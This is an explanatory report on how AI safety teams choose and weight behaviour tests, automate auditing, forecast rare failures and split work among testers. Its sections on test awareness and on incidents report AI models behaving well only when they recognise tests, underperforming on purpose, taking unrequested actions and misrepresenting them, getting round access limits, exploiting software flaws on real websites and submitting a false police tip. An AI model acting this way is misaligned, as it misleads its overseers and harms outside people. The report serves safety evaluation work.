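To combine the two kinds of result, a team has to weight each failure by the inverse of the probability that the behavior was tested. Each of the 50 suspect behaviors was certain to be tested, so each failure among them counts once. Each of the other behaviors had a 1 in 19 chance of being tested, so each failure among them counts 19 times. This gives an estimate of 20 × 1 + 2 × 19 = 58 faulty behaviors out of 1,000, or 5.8%. If the team reported only that 22 of 100 tests failed, a reader might think that 22% of the behaviors were faulty.

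Survey researchers call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after two statisticians who described it in 1952. Ensign and colleagues used a version of it to correct their policing model. If police spend 90% of their time in one neighborhood and 10% in the other, the corrected model discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. Extra patrols no longer made a neighborhood look worse, and in simulations the model's estimates settled close to the true crime rates.

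Weighting works only if every behavior had some chance of being tested. If the team had tested only its 50 suspect behaviors, weighting could not estimate how many of the other 950 would fail. Very small chances also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the team divided the 950 into 150 mildly suspicious behaviors, of which it tested 30, and 800 others, of which it tested 20. Each failure found among those 20 would count as 40 failures, so one unlucky draw could nearly double the estimate for the whole list.

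The team should also publish which behaviors it did not test. Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers document the statements they evaluated and how they decided whether a statement was "fact-checkable". A developer could publish its full list of behaviors and mark each one as tested because the team suspected it, tested because it was randomly selected, or not tested. For each untested behavior, it could say whether the reason was low priority, lack of time or lack of a valid test. Outsiders could then distinguish risks the developer could not measure from those it chose not to test. If some entries would help attackers, the developer could show those only to auditors.

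A developer can also lower its estimated failure rate by dividing harmless behaviors more finely. If it split 500 harmless behaviors into three each, the list would grow from 1,000 to 2,000 behaviors and the estimated rate would fall from 5.8% to 2.9%, with no change to the model. Outsiders need to see how the developer drew up the list before they can interpret a percentage.

### Errors that random tests leave in place

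A random sample of listed behaviors cannot include one that nobody thought of. In Shebl and colleagues' hospital study, nine incidents were of kinds that neither staff team had listed, so a random sample from the teams' lists would have missed all nine, however large it was.

Cheng's example from AI is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with this skill could hide its intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. Nobody knew about this skill when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Open-ended red-teaming and user reports can add such behaviors to the list of behaviors to test, but they can't show how many are still missing.

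Random selection can't correct a faulty test either, and false alarms distort the estimate most when real failures are rare. If a test wrongly fails 2% of harmless behaviors, a random sample of 50 will produce about one false failure. If one of the two failures in the example is false, the estimate for the 950 falls from 38 to 19. The team should check each failure in the random sample by hand, which is easy when there are only two.

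Models that recognize tests cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose a model recognizes three out of four tests and behaves well on those. If it would fail on 16% of the 950 behaviors in ordinary use, it will fail only 4% of the tests. The team would again see two failures in 50 and estimate 38 failing behaviors, but the real number would be 152. Testing more behaviors would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. To find the error, the team would have to make its tests harder to recognize or compare the results with what the model does in real use.

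## Does automated testing remove the need to choose?

AI models can now write tests, run them and score the results. If each test took only minutes to prepare, a safety team with 1,000 behaviors on its list could test far more than 100 of them. But people still choose which behaviors to test, and they have to check the results.

### How the tools work

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025. A Petri test has five steps:

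1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation that might bring out a behavior. For example, an agent that keeps a company's books might discover that its manager is hiding losses.
2. An AI model called the auditor turns this into a detailed scenario. It plays the user and simulates any tools, such as an email account.
3. The model under test, called the target, responds, and the conversation continues for many turns.
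4. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception.
5. People read the transcripts with the worst scores and decide whether the problem is real.

When Anthropic released Petri, it said a researcher could test an idea about a model's behavior with only minutes of hands-on effort. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version with 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target model, and judges from three companies scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

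The computing for one target probably costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars. At $1.84 a run, the average on the agent leaderboard, 362 conversations would cost about $670, plus the cost of the auditors and judges.

Bloom measures one behavior in more depth, while Petri looks for many at once. A researcher describes the behavior, and Bloom generates scenarios and estimates how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviors on 16 models. The tool's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Anthropic wanted a faster method partly because hand-built evaluations take a long time to develop and can go out of date, for instance when test questions leak into the training data of new models.

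Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026, as version 3.0 came out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version of Bloom that uses Petri's auditor and target.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testing a few hundred conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million answers, but a popular model may give a million answers in a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

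For each test prompt, testers estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behavior. This chance can be tiny, but testers can sometimes calculate it without waiting for the behavior to appear, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next.

Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts and finds that 100 have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, 10 have at least a 1 in 1 million chance, and one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The team would probably see no harmful answers. But each time the chance rises a hundredfold, the number of prompts that reach it falls tenfold. If that pattern continues, about one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 1 in 100 chance. A million prompts from users would include about 100 of these, enough to produce at least one harmful answer on average.

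The forecast depends on how the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues compared two assumptions about this, using harmful outputs about 19 substances and between 100 and 1,000 test prompts at a time. They concentrated on danger levels so high that a test set would contain, on average, fewer than one prompt above them. Their Gumbel-tail method, which predicted the frequency of dangerous prompts well, draws on extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their other method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, slightly underestimated how dangerous the worst prompts were and therefore greatly underestimated how common they were.

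*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends this work. It takes 7,725 prompts (25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions) and uses 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%. If F is the share of prompts whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds it, the chance is about 10% for 100 new prompts and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

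Both forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for prompts that the testers didn't try. The method also works only for failures that the team has thought of and has a way to recognize. Jones and colleagues could look for keywords when the subject was a named substance, but no keyword marks a slightly slanted political answer.

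### What the tools leave to people

Anthropic says that most of the time spent developing new seeds for Petri goes into thinking of possible behaviors and situations. Its staff draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, then try rough seeds on a few models and discard the seeds that are redundant or reveal little. The 70 new seeds include situations where several AI agents could collude and situations where the target learns private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

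The choice of seeds also affects the scores. Suppose 18 of the 181 seeds give a model a reason to deceive someone, and the model gets the maximum deception score of 1 on half of those and 0 on all the other seeds. Its average is 0.05. If the testers replace 18 of the other seeds with similar temptations to deceive, the average rises to 0.10, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary" and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The scores can show that one model deceives more than another on the same seeds, but they can't show how often either model deceives its users, because of selection bias.

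A judge can also rank transcripts correctly but misjudge their severity. If people rate the severity of three transcripts as 2, 5 and 8, and the judge rates them 1, 3 and 5, the two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated, but the judge understates the severity every time. Bloom's strong correlation with human labels is therefore better evidence that it ranks transcripts correctly than that it rates their severity accurately.

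Reading all 362 transcripts at five minutes each would take a person about 30 hours, while reading the 20 worst-scoring ones would take less than two. But if the judge misses a subtle failure, the transcript containing it won't be among those 20. A team could check for missed failures by also reading a few randomly chosen transcripts with good scores.

The auditor's simulated users also can't show how a model affects real people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety evaluations rely too much on fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming. They want more studies that measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. An auditor can simulate a novice asking for laboratory advice, but it can't test whether a real novice would manage to grow the cells. Writing scenarios faster would have done little to shorten the laboratory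 trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Could a model choose the tests?

If listing behaviors to test is what slows a team down, it might ask an AI model to write the list. Models can suggest plenty of ideas, but someone then has to judge which are worth pursuing.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE*, asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark used only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer on 77% of its 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

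With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 69%. So the model was probably worse than the researchers and may have been little better than random guessing.

Judging research proposals is similar to choosing tests, but the criteria differ. A good proposal might teach researchers something new about AI systems in general, while a routine test of an old problem can be worth running if the result could stop a release. A model could therefore be bad at judging proposals but adequate at choosing tests.

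Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard. Baig and colleagues chose it because research ideas are hard to verify any other way. But experts have blind spots, as the hospital teams that overlooked missed doses did, and a model that always agreed with experts would share those blind spots.

### Making a test seem real

Automation also doesn't solve the problem of models that recognize tests. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added an AI classifier that checks what the auditor is about to do and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. People also rewrote the seeds to include more concrete details, such as names and places. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

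That figure is based mainly on cases where a model's written reasoning identifies the situation as a test. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall as well, but has no firm evidence of how much. Some clues have to stay because they are part of the test. For example, testers who want to know what a model does with unusual authority have to give it that authority.

To make the scenarios more realistic, the testers put temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. As a result, some models missed or ignored them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but a lower score in such a test may only mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

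Testers can also use real software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their normal instructions and tools. The setup still runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems.

Live internet access makes a test more realistic, but it can also spoil the result and put other people at risk. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

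### When tests reached real websites

In August 2026, AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled by AISI. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

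Claude models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. But the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

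Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It would have been impossible without automation, since a person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work. Yet the fourth incident was discovered only because people were preparing files for an outside evaluator.

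Anthropic reported a group of milder cases on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

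In one case, on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

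Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the October cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic first examined hacking tests, then other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked for severe incidents before milder ones. That order is sensible, but it probably helps explain why the police heard about the tip so late. The 81 days cover both finding the case and reporting it, so Anthropic may have found it well before October.

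Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the behavior occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate the rate. The review was also unfinished in October, when Anthropic was still searching a much larger set of transcripts from situations it considered less risky.

Finding the cases created more work for people. Anthropic had to notify each agency involved, and it briefed the White House. It also began changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

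Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. It says the tools blocked every case in the report, but it already knew about those cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard that stops a task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. A model that submits a false tip on a website it has permission to visit would not trigger that safeguard.

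While the suspension lasts, Anthropic's testers have to use simulated websites or copies of real ones. They can easily copy the police tip form now that they know about the problem. But the original test exposed the behavior by sending the model to randomly selected pages, so nobody had to predict that it might send false information to the police. It would be much harder to build a copy of the web varied enough to reveal behavior that nobody predicted.

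## How could a team divide a fixed testing budget?

Automated tools reduce the work each test takes, but a team still has only so many days in which experts can plan tests and check the results. A test is worth running if its result could change a decision, such as whether to release a model, fix it, restrict it or monitor it more closely. The behavior with the highest expected harm may therefore not deserve most of those days, because the developer might put the same safeguards on the model whatever a test found.

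### What is a test result worth?

Suppose a developer will lose 100 if it releases a model with a certain bad behavior. A fix costs 20 and removes the whole loss. Without a test, the developer should either release the model as it is or pay for the fix, whichever has the lower expected cost. With a perfect test, it pays for the fix only if the model has the behavior. The value of the test is how much it lowers the expected cost.

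| Chance of the behavior | Cheaper choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1% × 100 = 1 | 1% × 20 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 10% | Release | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 20% | Either | 20 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| 90% | Fix | 20 | 90% × 20 = 18 | 20 − 18 = 2 |

The test is most valuable when there is a 20% chance that the model needs fixing, because releasing the model is then as good a choice as fixing it. At 90% the danger is much greater, but the test is less valuable because the developer should fix the model even without testing. The test could only prevent the one fix in ten that is unnecessary.

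Testing also adds little when a catastrophe has a cheap remedy. If the loss were a million and the fix cost 20, the developer should pay for the fix even if the chance of the behavior was only 1%. A perfect test would save it just 19.8 on average. In September 2026, Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its judgment of Claude Fable 5.1's biological risks, and it released the model with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Testing matters much more when the only remedy is expensive, such as abandoning a release.

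*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally, which they don't always do. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test catches the behavior in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If a model has a 20% chance of having the behavior, the test raises an alarm 24% of the time (16% correct and 8% false), and the resulting fixes cost 4.8 on average. The test misses the behavior 4% of the time, for an average loss of 4. The total is 8.8, so the test is worth 20 − 8.8 = 11.2, compared with 16 for a perfect test.

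If the chance beforehand is 10%, the imperfect test is worth 4.6. At 1% or 90%, it is worth nothing. An alarm would raise a 1% chance only to about 7%, still too low to justify the fix. A pass would lower a 90% chance only to about 67%, so the developer should still fix the model. This test can change the decision only if the chance beforehand is between about 3% and 53%.

A team should therefore work out what it could learn from a test before paying for it. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which is about companies trying out AI products, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit on what a pilot's results are worth. It recommends against a pilot that would cost more than its results are worth, unless someone states another reason for running it. For a safety test, that reason could be a legal requirement.

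A team can use sample size to decide in advance whether a test is worth running. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a laboratory can calculate which claims an evaluation could support before running it, given the rate of harm, the number of runs and the standard of evidence. For example, if a developer would delay a release over a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs is nearly useless because it would miss the behavior 97% of the time.

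A test can be useful even if its result cannot stop a release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers improve a coding agent. Whether a weakness found this way should also block the release depends on how often users would encounter it and how serious the consequences would be. The paper recommends giving each evaluation a clear role in some decision, partly because every additional evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret.

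### Cheap tests first

A team can often avoid an expensive test by running a cheap one first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains how this could work under EU law, which requires regulators to keep their demands in proportion to their aims.

A regulator's demand for an evaluation must meet three legal conditions. It must be suitable, meaning the evaluation provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome test would be equally effective. And it must be balanced, meaning the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and any intrusion into the developer's business or systems.

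Mougan and colleagues give four marks of an informative test:

- It is realistic, so a hacking test might include incomplete information and the noise of a real network.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a test that every model passes or fails can't do.
- It is specific to the risk, for instance because it measures a skill that an attacker would need.
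- It is rigorous, meaning that it is valid, reliable and in line with technical standards.

They apply these ideas to the risk that someone will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of their three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but testers must set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

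HonestCyberEval can serve as a cheap screening test to determine whether a costlier one is needed. If a model can't exploit a flaw when the test points to it, the model is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. Success is only weak evidence of risk, because a real attacker gets no such hints. A regulator could therefore require only HonestCyberEval at first, and then BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. EU law also requires precaution, which is a strong reason to continue testing until the testers are confident enough in their risk estimate.

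A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers got its best effort. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes hacking tests on which an older Meta model scored 5% when Meta ran them and 100% when other researchers used better methods. The model still had no dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's low score was poor evidence of that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models deliberately underperformed.

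An easy hacking test may no longer screen out any of the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known browser flaws, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI had already retired two easier hacking tests because recent models did too well on them. It also thinks Astra's ExploitBench score may be inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI built another version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

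Staged testing also requires judgment. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for comparing how informative different tests are, or for weighing that information against the burden of testing.

### One way to spend 100 days

The following allocation is an illustration, not a recommended standard. It is for a team of five with 20 working days before a release, or 100 staff-days.

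| Share | Days | What the team does | What would change the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core for severe risks | 40 | Tests four severe risks for ten days each | How close the model is to a dangerous threshold |
| Staged tests for uncertain risks | 25 | Screens ten behaviors for one day each, then tests three of them for five days each | How many behaviors need a second test |
| Random sample | 10 | Tests 50 behaviors drawn from the rest of the list, at five a day | Failures that the targeted tests missed |
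| New measures | 10 | Tries out a way to measure one behavior that has no good test | Whether a better measure could change a decision |
| Reserve | 15 | Investigates incidents and urgent reports | How much time past incidents took |

The core gets the largest share because mistakes about severe risks may be irreversible, and results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. The core partly breaks the rule that a test should be able to change a decision. If a developer will use strict biological safeguards anyway, another test of the model's knowledge of biology may not change any decision. In that case, the team should keep the ten days but spend them trying to get past the safeguards. Fixing the total in advance makes it harder for a team under pressure to justify skipping a time-consuming test just before a release.

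For the staged tests, the team should choose behaviors it is unsure about. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where uncertainty is largest and where more evaluation would help most. Giving all ten behaviors a five-day test would take 50 days, while screening them first takes 25 if no more than three need a second test. If six need a second test, the team has to borrow from the reserve or leave three unresolved, and it should record which.

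A team can also use early results to decide what to run next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on 824 recorded runs of an airline booking agent in 70 scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that can't be undone. For each scenario, their program keeps a range of plausible failure rates, which narrows as results come in. Before every run, it draws a rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score and picks the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few runs have wide ranges, so the program still tries them sometimes.

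With 50 runs, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly. A much simpler rule, which multiplied each scenario's impact by its observed failure rate and occasionally chose at random, found 82%. The adaptive method's advantage over an even spread shrank as the budget grew. With 700 runs, it found almost everything and the even spread found 81%.

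These figures probably overstate the practical gain. The score counts every failed run, so it rises even when the method repeatedly runs a scenario that the team already knows will fail. The data also come from one kind of task and from GPT-4o, an old model. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that if a scenario gets few runs because it hasn't failed yet, the team should regard it as unexamined rather than safe.

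The team can use the random sample to estimate how common failures are in the rest of the list, and should keep the sample even after it finds no failures.

Ten days is far too short for a laboratory trial or a long study of political influence, but the team could write and try out a questionnaire or help design a study that several organizations pay for. Without a protected share for this work, the team would spend the time on tests that produce a number before the release. Much of this work still needs doing. The International AI Safety Report calls research on measuring capabilities and real-world effects immature and fragmented.

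The reserve should reflect the team's own history. If incidents took 4, 9, 14 and 40 days in its last four test periods, a 15-day reserve would have been enough in three of them. Even a large organization can have a period like the fourth. After the hacking incident it reported in August, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and put several teams to work on security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, says AISI could resume most testing that week. Ticong reports that Anthropic also paused some external hacking evaluations.

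A team that still has its reserve near the end of the period can use it for second tests that it would otherwise have to skip.

### Who should test what?

If a developer, an outside auditor and a government institute each had 100 days and followed this plan, they would use a combined 120 days to test the same four severe risks. If the auditor and the institute divided those risks between them, two each, every risk would still get an outside test, and the two organizations would free another 40 days in total for other behaviors.

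Whether they should give up all the overlap depends on what a second test adds. In the invented case with the imperfect test and a 20% chance of the behavior, the first test is worth 11.2. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%, and a second test of the same quality is worth about 1.5. After two passes, a third test is worth nothing. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, that third test would still be worth about 7.6, so overlap makes most sense for severe risks. These figures assume that the tests make independent errors, so a second tester who repeats the developer's test will add much less.

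In practice, outside testers often examine the same areas as developers, with mixed results.

| Model and subject | Developer's finding | Outside finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced biology | Below OpenAI's provisional thresholds for its highest risk level | SecureBio saw its first answer to get full credit on a test of evading biological screening, though its practical feasibility is uncertain |
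| GPT-6 Astra, going beyond the assigned task | 0.0% on a new test, compared with 48.2% for an older model | AISI still saw such actions in a minority of cases |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AI research | Low risk | METR's findings were consistent with this |

The figures for Astra's new test come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI saw Astra carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers even when its instructions made the limits of the task explicit. The two tests used different situations, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only OpenAI's 0.0% could have concluded that the problem was gone.

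Outsiders don't always have to run new tests. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating new facts from analyzing evidence the developer already has. An auditor could check the developer's evidence for all four severe risks and run new tests only where it finds a weakness.

A sensible division gives each organization the work that others can't do. Developers have the training data, internal logs and early versions of the model. Governments have secret information and specialists in national security, so nuclear risks are an obvious subject for them. Microsoft's Crampton, quoted in UC Today's *The New Standard*, said that companies lack the expertise in large-scale risks that institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart have. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*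 reports that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards under agreements that the American institute signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. University groups and nonprofits are often better placed to study harms to particular communities.

Outside researchers also tend to focus on the same models. Reuel and colleagues found that most outside evaluations of social impacts concerned American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those models are popular. Their selection favored well-known models, but they think the pattern is real. Another study of bias in ChatGPT may teach us less than a first study of a model used mainly in one country.

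To coordinate, testers need to know what others are doing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often don't disclose the methods of outside assessments, sometimes don't name the evaluators, and frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risks. Governments could also share more, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) set out options for Britain and the EU, including recognizing each other's risk measurements and keeping a common register of incidents.

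A division of labor can also fail if one tester loses access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that outside testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Each severe risk therefore needs a substitute tester who can take over at short notice.

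Coordination among testers will soon matter more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Unless the auditors coordinate, they may all begin with hacking and biological weapons, which developers and governments already test for.

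### When incidents and user reports arrive

An incident changes the estimates a team used to make its list. In the invented case, suppose the team thought a behavior had a 1% chance of being present, too low for the imperfect test to be worth anything. If a user report raises the chance to 10%, the test becomes worth 4.6, and the behavior should move up the list. If the report includes a clear recording that raises the chance to 90%, the developer should fix the problem without waiting for the test. The team can then test whether the fix worked and whether the model does similar things elsewhere.

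OpenAI did something like this after the security incident involving Hugging Face. According to noze, an investigation by METR had found that agents given an impossible task looked for a way out and eventually cooperated on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI built the new test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned task, on which Astra scored 0.0%. It also introduced alignment evaluations that can stop a model from being used inside the company.

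Incidents can also change a company's broader judgment. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Incidents can also show that tests come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development, so a team may need to move some of its testing days well before the release.

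User reports need more careful handling than confirmed incidents because some harms produce few complaints. One credible report of severe harm should be enough to open an investigation. For milder problems, the team could review reports once a month and compare complaint rates, rather than totals, across languages and user groups.

A dramatic incident can also lead a team to devote too much of its testing time to tests prompted by that incident. To limit this, the team could take the days for new tests from the reserve first and require a written reason for taking any from the core or the random sample. It could also keep tests for old problems from filling the list by giving each new test an end date, perhaps three releases later, after which someone has to argue for keeping it.

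### Should a team publish its plan?

If an outside team publishes its testing plan, the developer can see which behaviors the team won't test. The developer could then train the model to do well on the listed behaviors and neglect the rest. Publishing adds less risk when the team works for the developer, since the company already knows what that team tests.

The outside team can publish its criteria and the number of days in each share but keep the exact tests and the random draw secret until the developer has finished training. A random sample of 50 of the 950 behaviors would probably miss a single neglected one, but if the developer neglects 100, the sample is more than 99% likely to include at least one of them. Random sampling discourages widespread neglect much better than it protects against a single hidden problem, which is another reason to keep the severe risks in the core.

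OpenAI similarly keeps some test material out of training. In its fixed tests of attempts to get past Astra's safeguards, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Resisting those prompts is better evidence that Astra can resist new attacks.

Keeping the whole plan secret would prevent this kind of gaming, but outsiders could not tell whether the team had neglected a risk, and other testers could not fill the gaps. How much to reveal is still an open question. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for using game theory to study it, including when testers should share information. It also warns that a simple mathematical model could leave out important features of real testing and mislead people who rely on it.
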